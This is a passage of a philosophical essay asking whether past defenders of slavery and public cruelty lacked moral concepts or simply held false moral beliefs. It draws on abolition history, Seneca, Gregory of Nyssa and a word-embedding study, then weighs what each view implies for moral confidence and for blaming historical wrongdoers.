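Past societies more plausibly lacked the concept of equal human rights. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that before the abolitionists, many people, especially in America, saw Africans as suitable recipients of charity but did not think anyone owed them justice. A critic could call a brutal slaveholder cruel or inhumane, but could not accuse him of violating a slave's rights. Enlightenment writers and abolitionists then spread the idea that all rational beings have natural rights, regardless of the law.

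If decent treatment is charity, a master who withholds it is a worse man for it, but the slave has no claim against him. So someone without the concept of a natural right might object to flogging a slave but not to owning one.

Lack of a concept of human rights cannot excuse Calhoun or Hammond. Black petitioners in Massachusetts had claimed a natural right to freedom in 1774, and Hammond understood Jefferson's claim of equality well enough to call it absurd. It is more plausible that the Romans lacked the concept. Their law gave citizens many protections, but few people seem to have thought that anyone had rights simply as a human being. Yet even without a theory of human rights, Aristotle's opponents had called slavery unjust, and Seneca condemned the killing in the arena.

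Buchanan and Powell also see the idea that some rights cannot be forfeited as progress. They say people once widely believed that a murderer, thief or traitor lost all his rights, including any right not to be tortured. Many people at the Place de Grève must have thought something similar about Damiens. But someone who thinks a traitor forfeits his rights already has the concept of a right and is mistaken about how people lose them. Montaigne also condemned such torture without having the idea of an unforfeitable right.

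Their non-moral example is the concept of an institution. They argue that for most of history, most people thought arrangements such as slavery were part of nature, and so did not ask whether they were just. This fits Benson's slave, but not the Greeks who said that slavery was only a convention or the Roman jurists who defined it as an institution contrary to nature.

Buchanan and Powell do not always separate new concepts from new beliefs. In their list of types of progress, they class the extension of basic rights to women and people of colour as better reasoning, because it removes an arbitrary limit on a concept people already have. Later they list the expansion of the group to whom we owe justice as a conceptual improvement. They add that calling such changes simply conceptual is misleading, because people's beliefs and feelings usually change too. Much of the progress they describe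 is therefore compatible with the view that past defenders of cruelty held false moral beliefs.

### A concept of a person that covers everyone

Seneca's concept of a person included slaves. In his forty-seventh letter, he answers the remark "They are slaves" by saying that they are human beings who come from the same stock as their masters and breathe and die as their masters do. He wants masters to treat their slaves kindly but does not ask masters to free them. So a person could regard slaves as human and still accept slavery.

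Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, went much further in a sermon of the late fourth century. He was preaching on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which the speaker boasts of buying slaves. Pearse (2019), in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery*, reprints the passage in English, and it contains several arguments:

- Human beings are free by nature and have free will, so a master who enslaves them overturns God's law.
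- God gave humans authority over animals, not over one another.
- A human being is made in God's image, so no one could pay what he is worth. "How many obols did you reckon the equivalent of the likeness of God?" Gregory asks, an obol being a small coin.
- God freed humanity from slavery to sin and would not enslave it himself, so no one else may.
- Master and slave have the same ancestors, feel the same pains and pleasures, and will face the same judgement. Only a written contract makes one the owner of the other, and worms could eat it.

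Gregory condemned owning human beings, not just treating them badly, but scholars disagree about what he wanted his listeners to do. Ilaria Ramelli reads the sermon as abolitionist. Huffmaster (2019) finds this reading hard to maintain because Gregory never calls for abolition, and Pearse likewise thinks he was explaining a biblical text.

According to *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (2009), no other surviving ancient text condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory's sermon. His listeners did not need a new concept to follow him, even though the sermon's rarity might suggest that almost nobody else had the concept he was using. He took his premises from Genesis and the Psalms, which his congregation accepted, and from facts that anyone could observe. He also asked a series of questions that he expected his listeners to be able to answer. Most Christians accepted the same premises and did not conclude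 that slavery had to end.

Buchanan and Powell give the disturbing example of Madame de Sévigné, a French aristocrat who seems not to have seen the people around her as human. In a letter to her daughter, which they take from Alexis de Tocqueville, she writes as a loving mother and grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She calls this "a fine example". Buchanan and Powell conclude that she could not even recognise the victims as suffering human beings.

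Her letter suggests otherwise, because she hoped the deaths would teach other people to respect governors and not to throw stones into their gardens. Such a lesson works only on people who fear pain and understand a warning. She seems to have known that the victims suffered and not to have cared. Buchanan and Powell's own explanation is that extreme inequality damages empathy and biases the judgement of those who benefit from it. This would explain her indifference whether or not she lacked a concept.

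### Putting cruelty first

Gregory accuses the slave owner mainly of pride, because he claims a power that belongs to God. The political theorist Shklar (1982), in *Putting Cruelty First*, explains why a Christian might choose that charge. She defines cruelty as wilfully inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. A believer can hate cruelty intensely, but if sins are offences against God, the worst must be pride, which rejects him. Someone who ranks cruelty as the worst vice judges it by what it does to the victim and lets no higher purpose excuse it. Shklar thinks Montaigne and his eighteenth-century disciple Montesquieu ranked it this way.

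Shklar developed the essay in her book *Ordinary Vices* (1984). According to Kirkus Reviews, she observes that cruelty received surprisingly little attention in Aristotle's and Aquinas's lists of evils. But Aquinas does discuss cruelty briefly in his *Summa Theologiae*, drawing on Seneca's *On Mercy*, so the lists are not good evidence for the incompetence diagnosis, on which earlier thinkers lacked the concept. Seneca defines cruelty as harshness in exacting punishment. He distinguishes it from the savagery of people who take pleasure in torture, which came to be called "sadism" in the nineteenth century.

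People changed their view of how bad cruelty is compared with other vices. An official at Damiens's execution could have seen that the torture was cruel and thought an attack on the king much worse. That is a belief about how much cruelty matters. Shklar doubts that many people even now would accept all the consequences of treating cruelty as the worst vice, so people can hardly need to do so to understand what wrongness is.

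Shklar also finds an explanation in Montesquieu for why Christian conquerors and slaveholders denied that their victims were men. If they admitted it, he wrote, "a suspicion might arise that we were not Christian". Montesquieu was satirizing people he opposed, but the motive he describes makes sense only for people who knew how Christians ought to treat other human beings. Spanish conquerors had heard this from Pope Paul III, who declared in 1537 that Native Americans were truly human and that no one should enslave them.

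### Wrongs without a name

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a well-known example of a gap in shared concepts. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched and kissed her against her will. She left her job and applied for unemployment benefit. When asked why she had left, she cited "personal reasons", and the state refused her claim. In 1975, women planning to speak out about such treatment needed a name for it and settled on "sexual harassment".

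Fricker calls Wood's difficulty a hermeneutical injustice. When a group has little say in how its society describes things, the society may lack shared ideas that fit some of the group's experiences, so its members struggle to understand those experiences or explain them to others. Fürst (2023) treats what was missing as a concept, while Ferguson, in *What Are Hermeneutical Resources*, describes it as a label for the experience. Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs* that such labels let people see an experience as a new instance of something they already know how to judge, though they also distort it somewhat. If Maitra is right, Wood had the moral concepts she needed but lacked a quick way to connect them with what had happened to her.

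Most cruelties in the historical record do not fit Fricker's idea, because people already had the concepts to describe them. For example, people could say that a man was pulled apart by horses, and Lesis told his mother that a wicked man was whipping him.

The sexual abuse of enslaved women is a better example of a missing concept. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs describes how her master began making obscene proposals to her when she was in her teens. The law gave her no protection, and there was no common name for years of sexual pressure from a man who controlled her life. Because of conventional ideas about female purity, readers might blame her instead of him. The lack of a name made her story harder to tell, but she understood what he had done and explained at length why it was wrong.

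A gap of this kind also explains less of perpetrators' behaviour. Fricker accepts that the professor lacked the concept too, but he did not need it to know that Wood did not want him to kiss her. Hammond also did not need a new word to see what was wrong with abusing a twelve-year-old he owned.

### New concepts or a deeper grasp of old ones

Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, argues that people make moral progress by deepening their grasp of concepts they already have. If a reformer used an entirely new moral concept, nobody could understand her, and the insight could not spread. Moody-Adams infers that ignorance of new moral ideas cannot explain the moral failures of past societies. She blames their refusal to examine their own practices, an affected ignorance she attributes to many defenders of slavery.

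Her premise is plausible, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. A concept can be new even if it combines familiar ones. People understood "sexual harassment" quickly because they already knew about sex, coercion and work, but the concept still helped them notice and discuss wrongs they had previously passed over. Buchanan and Powell cite it as an entirely new concept for this reason. Past societies may therefore have overlooked some wrongs partly because nobody had yet combined the relevant ideas.

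This concession is not enough to support the incompetence diagnosis. If people could have built the missing concept from ones they already had, they were no more incompetent than Wood was. They would have been more seriously incompetent only if they could not have understood the concept when someone explained it, but Gregory and the abolitionists evidently expected their audiences to understand.

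*The dynamics of moral progress* argues that moral progress comes mainly from changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions, rather than from new concepts or deeper understanding. It criticises Moody-Adams's account as too intellectual and individualistic. On this view, someone could have all the right concepts and still not use them well until circumstances changed.

### Word records

Digitised books let researchers trace how people used moral words over long periods, but a simple word count would miss any concept that people had no single word for. Seneca, for example, had no single word for sadism.

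Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used a more sophisticated method, word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a computer can measure how close two words are. The researchers used a separate set for each decade from 1800 to 1999, built from English-language books that Google scanned.

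They then took words from a dictionary of moral terms, divided them into positive and negative ones, and added an equal number of emotionally neutral words. For any other word, such as "slavery", they asked three questions:

1. Is it closer to the average moral word or the average neutral word?
2. Is it closer to the positive moral words or the negative ones?
3. Which of ten moral categories, such as fairness, harm or betrayal, is it closest to?

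To check the method, they removed one dictionary word at a time and had the program classify it. With embeddings from the 1990s, the program separated moral from neutral words 84 per cent of the time and positive from negative ones 90 per cent of the time. It chose the correct category from the ten 59 per cent of the time.

In the early nineteenth century, "slavery" lay near the border between positive and negative words. It became significantly more negative over the next two centuries, with an apparent shift toward the negative around the American Civil War. But Xie and colleagues found no significant trend in how closely it was associated with moral words in general. This fits the view that writers already treated slavery as a moral matter in 1800 and that later writers judged it more harshly, although there may have been a trend that the study did not detect.

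The method does not directly measure what anyone believed. A pamphlet denying that slavery is a sin puts "slavery" near "sin", just as a sermon against slavery does. The results also cannot show what most enslaved people thought, because hardly any of them published books. Changes in a word's meaning can look like changes in morality. In the program's results, "gay" became more morally relevant, partly because the word had come to refer to homosexuality. A period model has similar problems because it is trained on the same kind of text.

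Even a real change in sentiment need not involve a new concept. If people in 1800 thought slavery permissible and their grandchildren thought it wrong, the word "slavery" would move towards the negative end of the sentiment scale even though both generations meant the same thing by "wrong". To find out whether the earlier generation lacked a concept, we would have to read their responses to objections. The British Parliament had been debating the abolition of the slave trade since 1789, and the trade's defenders replied that it was necessary and profitable and that its critics exaggerated its cruelty. They would have had no reason to dispute how cruel it was unless they understood why cruelty mattered.

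## What each diagnosis means for confidence, persuasion and blame

The British defenders of the slave trade lost their argument in Parliament in 1807, and almost nobody takes their side today. Most of the inferences we might draw from either diagnosis of their error are weaker than they look. If they had no proper grasp of wrongness, we may be able to ignore their opinion, but it is hard to explain how anyone managed to argue with them, and blaming them seems unfair. If they understood morality and were mistaken, their disagreement gives us more reason to doubt our own view, and they seem more clearly guilty.

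### Discounting dissenters

A well-informed person who disagrees with you normally gives you some reason to reconsider. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that people who reject the moral fixed points give us no such reason, because they "are not our epistemic peers when it comes to moral matters". An epistemic peer is someone as well placed as you are to answer a question. Tens of millions of people reject the scientific consensus that the Earth is more than 7,000 years old, but geologists need not doubt it for that reason. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add that someone who rejects the fixed points may be our equal or superior on other subjects.

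But geologists have a defence that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau lack. They can explain how they date rocks, and a doubter can learn the method without first agreeing about the Earth's age. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau make agreement with the fixed points part of their definition of full competence, so when they set aside a Roman who denies one, they rely on the proposition he disputes.

It is sometimes reasonable to treat an absurd answer as evidence against the person who gives it. The philosopher David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends in a restaurant who each work out in their heads each person's share of the bill. If one gets $43 and the other gets $45, both should become less confident. But if one gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can be sure that answer is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reason the same way about someone who sees nothing wrong with slaughtering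 people for fun.

The friend who said the share was $450 will take it back when he looks at the bill, because he agrees that no share can be larger than the total. A Roman who thought nothing counted against killing captives for sport might not accept any similar check on his view. He could also point to neighbours who agreed with him, but their agreement was weak evidence because they had all grown up with the games.

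A later age could dismiss us in the same way. Suppose that in 2300 nearly everyone believes it is a conceptual truth that killing a pig because you like bacon is pro tanto wrong. They might find our denial almost crazy, conclude that we had a confused grasp of wrongness, and give our opinion no weight. Protesting that we understand the word "wrong" would not help us, since a Roman could have made the same protest.

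Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could answer that the people of 2300 would be right to dismiss us only if their proposition really was a conceptual truth. But those people would have to use their own understanding of wrongness to decide whether it was, as we have to use ours. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also accept that some propositions seem evidently true even after long reflection but turn out to be false, and that we cannot rule out that the fixed points are among them.

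The error diagnosis offers better grounds for discounting some dissenters. Hammond had a fortune at stake in slavery, and no one should judge a case in which he has such a stake. We can know this about Hammond without first deciding whether slavery was wrong. We can also check that his claims that slaves were happy were false. He would have accepted both as reasons to distrust a witness in a land dispute. These grounds do not cover people who defended cruelty without profiting from it. They also give us reason to distrust our own views when we profit from what we defend.

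If the Romans had lacked the concept of wrongness altogether, they would have had no view about whether cruelty was wrong, just as the child who has never heard of prime numbers has no view about which numbers are prime. We would then have no dissent to discount, though we might still have clashed with them over what to do.

If past defenders of cruelty lacked the relevant moral concepts, that would protect the fixed points from the objection that whole societies denied them. But it would also weaken Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's case for them. They say that people across times and cultures have endorsed the fixed points, and a society that cannot think a proposition cannot endorse it.

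### The inductive worry about our own era

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. (He is not Bernard Williams, the philosopher who wrote about Greek slavery.) He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that has very large numbers of victims and for which many members of a society share responsibility.

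He first argues by induction from history. Nearly every past society oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or birth, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of the people responsible sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. He argues that we, much like the Romans, can see how far our values have come without seeing how far they have to go.

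He accepts that the induction may one day fail, since some generation could be the first to get everything right. But that generation's parents will most likely have gotten nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

His second argument does not depend on history. Suppose there are fifteen independent ways in which our practices might be catastrophically wrong, for example in how we treat animals, prisoners or the very poor, and in each case you are 95 per cent confident that we are not making the mistake. Your confidence that we are making none of them should then be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so you should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one catastrophe is under way.

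The result depends on assuming that the possible mistakes are independent. Some exclude each other, such as punishing criminals far too harshly and far too leniently, which makes it a little more likely that we are making at least one mistake. But others may occur together, because a society that reasons badly about one excluded group probably reasons badly about others. That would make it more likely that we have avoided all fifteen. Evan Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than fifteen, so his conclusion could hold even if some mistakes occur together.

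One reply is that history also shows improvement. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a post on the blog 200 Proof Liberals, sets that worry beside the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that the decline of slavery, torture and wars of genocide is a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. If he is right, current moral beliefs deserve more trust than earlier ones, just as the latest measurement in a series deserves more trust than the first when the series keeps getting closer to some figure.

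That comparison works best when the measurements are independent, and opposition to slavery may not have developed independently in different places. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that although people in many civilisations questioned slavery, lasting and successful moral advocacy against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It then spread through the empire and eventually the world. If people reliably discovered moral truths, we might expect several such movements to have begun separately. Brown concludes that abolition was not inevitable. The belief that slavery is wrong may still be true, but today's worldwide agreement gives us less reason for confidence in it than independent agreement would.

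Evan Williams argues that because past societies made grave moral mistakes, we are probably making them too. His argument cannot support a general scepticism about morality, because anyone who began to doubt that slavery and torture were wrong would lose the evidence that past societies were mistaken.

The defenders of cruelty in the historical record mostly held principles much like ours, but combined them with exceptions, excuses and false factual claims. If our mistakes are like theirs, we should be most suspicious of our own exceptions and excuses, and of any factual claim that it suits us to believe. We have much less reason to doubt that killing people for fun is wrong.

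If past societies had instead been conceptually incompetent, we would have to worry about errors that we cannot yet describe. Evan Williams mentions that we might be catastrophically wrong about an issue nobody has raised. Nobody can search for such an error directly. He recommends treating intellectual progress as morally urgent, and saving resources so that we can change quickly when we find out what we have been doing wrong.

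### What "we" have learned about slavery

Wilson asks how we can know that slavery is wrong when thoughtful ancestors with the same basic emotions considered it acceptable. She answers that humanity has learned it. She compares this to the knowledge that water is H2O, which "we" have even though many individuals have never learned any chemistry. Similarly, "we" sent a man to the moon, although the people of Redbridge, a London borough, did not.

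In her view, who counts as "we" depends on our purposes. If we include ancient slaveholders, we can say that we once accepted slavery and have since learned better through discussion, protest, observation and experiment. Including them encourages us to ask how we learned, and may make us more alert to wrongs we still tolerate. She concludes that ancient slavery must have been wrong, because otherwise we would have learned nothing about it since.

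Wilson does not think every change in morals is learning. In some societies families care for old people at home, and in others many old people live in care homes. Each arrangement has advantages, and she doubts that humanity could discover that one is better.

A defender of slavery could accept all this and say that humanity has forgotten something it used to know. Wilson says that one set of beliefs is better than another if moving to it would be learning and moving back would be a loss, but this does not tell us which changes are learning and which are losses. Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher who has studied abolition in detail, offers a way to find out without assuming that our own view is correct. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging the process by which people changed their minds. If they did so by reducing their biases and trying out new ways of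 living together, we have reason to think that they learned something.

Wilson's account suits the error diagnosis better, because Wilson compares us to a penitent who looks back on his past beliefs as false and his past actions as wrong. Someone who gains a new concept may have no earlier belief to take back. A child who learns what a prime number is, for example, had no beliefs about primes before.

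### How people changed their minds

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s before he became an Anglican priest. Anderson begins a lecture on British abolition with his story. As the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells it, Newton was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade. He came to view it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

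Newton's memoir, *An Authentic Narrative*, makes it hard to believe that he had no concept of wrongness that could apply to slaves until somebody gave him one, some time before he published a pamphlet against the slave trade in 1788. The memoir appeared in 1764, more than twenty years before the abolition campaign began. Newton writes there that he never doubted that the trade was lawful, but also that its chains and shackles sometimes shocked him and that he had often prayed for "a more humane calling". He could already see that his work was inhumane, but he did not conclude that he ought to stop.

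The campaign that helped to change his mind relied heavily on information. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures of the trade's horrors spread across Britain within a few years, local groups flooded Parliament with petitions, and people of every class and denomination stopped buying slave-grown sugar. One famous print showed the decks of the slave ship *Brookes*, with hundreds of people lying side by side in rows. Viewers learned from it how the trade carried its captives, and had to draw the moral conclusion themselves. The print would have had no effect on people who had no idea that treating human beings like that could be wrong.

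The campaign's timing can also be explained without a new moral concept. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces it to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. In the late 1780s, a group formed to persuade the British authorities to abolish the slave trade.

The campaign's success with pictures and facts counts against the claim that its audience completely lacked the concept. It does not refute Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's broader charge of deficiency, which also covers failures of imagination, since a vivid picture is a good way to correct those. But if a picture alone changes someone's mind, it is hard to tell whether they had such a deficiency or simply held a false belief.

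Anderson thinks argument alone did little to move slaveholders. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, an interview mostly about the United States, she says many of them believed they were doing right, because powerful people tend to mistake their own interests for what morality requires. Abstract principles did not correct this, since a planter could accept the Golden Rule and reply that he treated his slaves as he would want a master to treat him if he were a slave.

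Even opponents of slavery could be biased. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet condemned slavery in 1781 as a violation of rights, but he feared economic collapse and proposed freeing slaves so gradually that many would have stayed enslaved for decades. This may have been a tactical concession to slave owners, but Anderson is right that when he argued for women's rights, he wanted women to have them at once, without waiting for their husbands to adjust. He had the concept of a right but gave it less force when the victims were black.

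Slaves supplied evidence that the philosophers had left out. Anderson says that every slave who escaped in effect declared that they did not accept the system. Slaves continually fled north, with no similar movement of free workers south to seek masters. This was powerful evidence against the claim that slaves were better off than wage labourers, and anyone could understand it without settling the foundations of ethics. Slaves also published testimony, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotts that made it harder for powerful people to carry on as usual.

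She compares these methods with the blind trials that scientists use to guard against wishful thinking. We should trust the results of a blind trial more than a doctor's hunch, even though the trial can still give the wrong answer. Similarly, we should have more confidence in moral conclusions that people reached after hearing from the people affected.

Protest is hard to use as evidence because it can change what people do without changing what they think. Enslaved people in Jamaica launched a huge rebellion at the end of 1831, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833. Some members may have decided that slavery was wrong, and others that it had become too dangerous to keep. Parliament also agreed to compensate the owners with £20 million, which an owner could take without conceding that slavery was wrong. Only the people who changed their minds tell us much about which concepts they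 had.

Disruption is not a reliable guide to the truth either. According to the University of Bath summary, social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive. And some victims cannot protest, so other people's sympathy and arguments must sometimes be enough, as they were when Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822.

Self-interest does not explain British abolition well. The New York Review of Books reports the historian Seymour Drescher's finding that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain gave it up in 1807, a decision he called "econocide". Most petitioners owned no slaves, so they had little to lose by listening. But we would expect this under the error diagnosis, since people with less to lose can more easily admit a mistake.

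Many abolitionists changed their minds only in part. William Wilberforce led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade for about twenty years. Yet in 1807, according to the Acton Institute, he still thought slavery itself should continue for a while because he considered the slaves "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom. He found the trade revolting, so he clearly applied moral concepts to its victims, but he was wrong about what they could do.

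Experience corrected some of these remaining errors. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) studies what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where governments and landowners tried systems of free labour. Freed people disputed the terms, won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about black people. Abolitionists already had some understanding of freedom, and one could say either that they improved it or that they gave up false beliefs about what freedom required.

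### Ignorance as an excuse

A person can do wrong without being to blame for it. If someone has secretly filled the sugar bowl with arsenic, a host who serves it to a guest does something terrible but has no way of knowing. Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that moral ignorance can excuse people in the same way.

He asks us to imagine a lord among the Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey in the second millennium BCE. The lord buys and sells people, makes them work without pay and splits up families when it suits him. He knows that it is bad to be a slave, as it is bad to be ill, but he has never heard anyone say that it is wrong to own one. Rosen's argument then runs roughly as follows:

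1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
2. This is as true of ignorance about morality as of ignorance about facts.
3. He is to blame for being ignorant only if he culpably failed to take reasonable care over what he believed.
4. The lord took as much care as anyone could expect, since he would have had to be a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong.
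5. So the lord is not to blame for owning slaves.

Rosen describes a lord who falsely believes that he is entitled to own people. This lord fits the error diagnosis, but Rosen still excuses him. People who assume that only conceptual incompetence could excuse past slaveholders overlook the possibility that false moral beliefs could excuse them too.

The fourth step is open to doubt. Hittite law offered rewards for returning runaway slaves, so the lord must have known that slaves took great risks to escape. That gave him at least a reason to wonder whether they had a complaint. But their wish to escape may have seemed no more puzzling to him than a prisoner's wish to leave prison. We also know too little about the Hittites to say that nobody ever objected, since slaves left almost no records.

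The argument is much weaker for a planter in 1850, who had heard the objections many times. But Rosen extends it in *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2004). If the planter failed to examine the evidence, we have to ask whether he knew that he should. If he did not, we have to ask whether he was to blame for not knowing, and so on. Rosen thinks the planter is to blame only if, at some point in this chain, he knowingly did what he thought he should not. We can seldom be confident that anyone did this, so we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

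This conclusion is hard to accept because it makes complacency an excuse. A planter who sometimes suspected that he ought to listen to the abolitionists, but didn't listen, would be guilty, while one too pleased with himself ever to suspect it would be innocent. Moody-Adams's account of affected ignorance can justify blaming the first man, but the second seems at least as bad.

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up adoring his father and watching him work, and as an adult he too sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him, and he is content with his desires. Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong.

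The incompetence diagnosis describes past defenders of cruelty as people much like JoJo, and Wolf suggests that slave owners of the 1850s may have been less than fully responsible for similar reasons. But unlike JoJo, the planters could tell right from wrong in most of their dealings, and the practice they misjudged enriched them. Many people brought up in the same society concluded that slavery was wrong. Sarah and Angelina Grimké, the daughters of a slaveholding judge in South Carolina, became leading abolitionists. Their example does not prove that every planter could have done the same, but it makes it harder to assume that they were unable to.

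Someone who had no moral concepts would be excused in a more drastic way. P. F. Strawson observed in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that we do not resent very young children or people with certain severe mental illnesses as we resent other adults. We try to manage them or protect ourselves from them, and we do not expect them to answer for what they did. To excuse Roman spectators on these grounds, we would have to stop regarding them as people one could have argued with, even though Seneca, who knew them, did argue with them.

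In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Elizabeth Harman argues that moral ignorance never excuses wrongdoing. She holds that people are to blame for wrongdoing that comes from caring too little about what matters morally, by which she means things such as another person's pain, not morality in the abstract. One of her examples is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its business. Max is still to blame, because if he cared enough about the people he kills, he would not find it so easy to believe that he should kill them.

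On Harman's view, even a complete lack of moral concepts might not be a full excuse, because a person can care about someone's pain without having the concept of wrongness. Concern can also conflict with moral belief. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he likes Jim too much to turn him in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a person, whatever he believes about morality. A Roman who felt nothing for a dying captive lacked this concern, which would be a fault in him whether or not he understood the concept of wrongness.

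It is less clear that people can always be blamed for not caring. If a man's upbringing has made him unable to feel for slaves, Wolf would ask how he could have done better. Harman could reply that we blame people for what they are like, even when they could not have avoided being that way. Philosophers still disagree about this, and knowing more about Roman concepts would not settle it.

Evan Williams thinks a person's guilt depends little on whether their mistake is moral or factual. He compares two men who advocate killing all Jews. The first thinks it is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, while the second believes that all Jews are plotting to overthrow civilisation. Williams does not consider the first man much guiltier than the second. He says sincerity might reduce the punishment such people deserve, but their lives would still have been moral failures.

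His example works because both men believe something vile without good evidence. The host with the arsenic also made a factual mistake, but he is innocent. How someone came to be wrong, and what he was ready to do because of it, seem to matter more than whether he was wrong about morality or about the facts.

### Blame across historical distance

Miranda Fricker gives more weight to what a person's society made it possible to think when she judges blame. In *Epistemic Injustice* she discusses Herbert Greenleaf, a character in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, which is set in the 1950s. Greenleaf's son has disappeared, and the son's girlfriend, Marge, suspects Ripley of killing him. Greenleaf dismisses her suspicion as female intuition, but she is right. Fricker thinks he does Marge an injustice but is not to blame, because his society had not yet developed the critical understanding of sexism he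 needed to recognise it.

She distinguishes routine moral judgements, which apply a society's existing moral ideas in the usual way, from exceptional ones, which go beyond them. She thinks we can blame people for failing to make a routine judgement, but not for failing to make an exceptional one. In the exceptional case, she thinks we may still feel a kind of disappointed resentment, because the person could have done better than their society expected.

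By this standard, it would be unfair to blame an ordinary Roman for not sharing Seneca's view of the games. This excuse does not cover every Roman cruelty. Petronius's Echion makes a routine judgement when he complains that a slave is going to the beasts for something he was forced to do, so an owner who sent an innocent slave there could not plead that this objection was unavailable to him. In the American South of the 1850s, even people who hated the judgement that slavery was wrong were familiar with it. That did not quite make it routine, since most white Southerners treated abolitionism as a foreign and dangerous doctrine.

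Bernard Williams raised the more radical possibility that we need not judge distant societies at all. *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) distinguishes real from notional confrontations between two outlooks. A confrontation is real if some group of people could live by either outlook. It is notional if people know about both but there is at least one they could not live by in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. For example, nobody now can live the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams held that when a confrontation is notional, we can suspend judgements such as "right" and "wrong" about the other outlook, a view he called the relativism of distance.

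According to Wilson, Williams argues that it is meaningless to say that the Aztecs were wrong to kill their captives and eat their hearts. She suggests that this is because her readers have no historical connection with the Aztecs, so there is no "we" who could have learned better, though readers in Mexico may well have such a connection. Williams's own chapter on relativism is more cautious. It does not call such judgements meaningless, and it suggests that justice may be an exception because modern people still have to take past ideas about justice seriously. In an earlier book, *Morality* (1972), he discussed the horror that Hernán Cortés's soldiers felt at Aztec human sacrifice. He thought it absurd to dismiss their reaction as parochial, since it showed that they saw the victims as human beings.

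Nobody could bring back the Roman games as the Romans knew them, so our confrontation with that outlook is probably notional. But people objected to ancient slavery as unjust at the time, and arguments that some people are naturally fit to serve others have never quite gone away. If Williams is right to make an exception for justice, distance does not excuse us from judging slavery.

Fricker argues in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance* (2010) that Williams applied his relativism in the wrong place. In her view, distance can make blame inappropriate, because people in the past may have been in no position to think what we think, but this doesn't mean we should stop judging that what they did was wrong. Wilson similarly says that we could choose to regard the ancients as blameless in their slave practices, much as we do not call someone ignorant for never having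 had the chance to learn chemistry, but she still concludes that their slavery must have been wrong.

### Being at fault for either

Incompetence usually excuses a person more than a false belief does. Someone who could not form the thought that an act was wrong had no chance to be guided by that thought, whereas someone with a false belief at least had the means to correct it. There are exceptions, because people can be to blame for their incompetence, and they can hold false beliefs through no fault of their own.

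Benson's slave falsely believes that slavery is reasonable because he has never known anything else, and it would be grotesque to blame him for it. Newton's 1788 pamphlet describes how a man might become incompetent through his own fault. Newton says he knows of no way of making money, not even highway robbery, that tends so directly to "efface the moral sense" as the slave trade. Suppose a sailor on a slave ship flogs people for refusing to eat, knowing at first that he shouldn't, until he can no longer see anything wrong with it. By then he may no longer understand what counts as wrong, but he is still to blame because he destroyed his understanding by acting against it.

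A whole society is in a different position from this sailor. No Roman child chose to grow up with the games, and nobody is to blame for what his great-grandparents taught their children. But individuals raised this way still made choices. The magistrate who bought prisoners for a show had more power to question it than a boy in the top row, and more reason to think about it, because he was paying for it.

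Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that ignorance of particular facts, such as not knowing that a spear has a sharp point, can make an act involuntary and so excuse it, but that ignorance of how one ought to act is no excuse and is itself blameworthy. He also compared people who become unjust by acting unjustly to a man who makes himself ill by ignoring his doctors and then cannot recover just by wishing to. His defence of slavery involved both kinds of ignorance. By his own standard, he might be excused for underestimating what slaves could do, if he had no good way of finding out, but not for concluding that a man who cannot deliberate may be owned by another.

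## Language models trained on the texts of past eras

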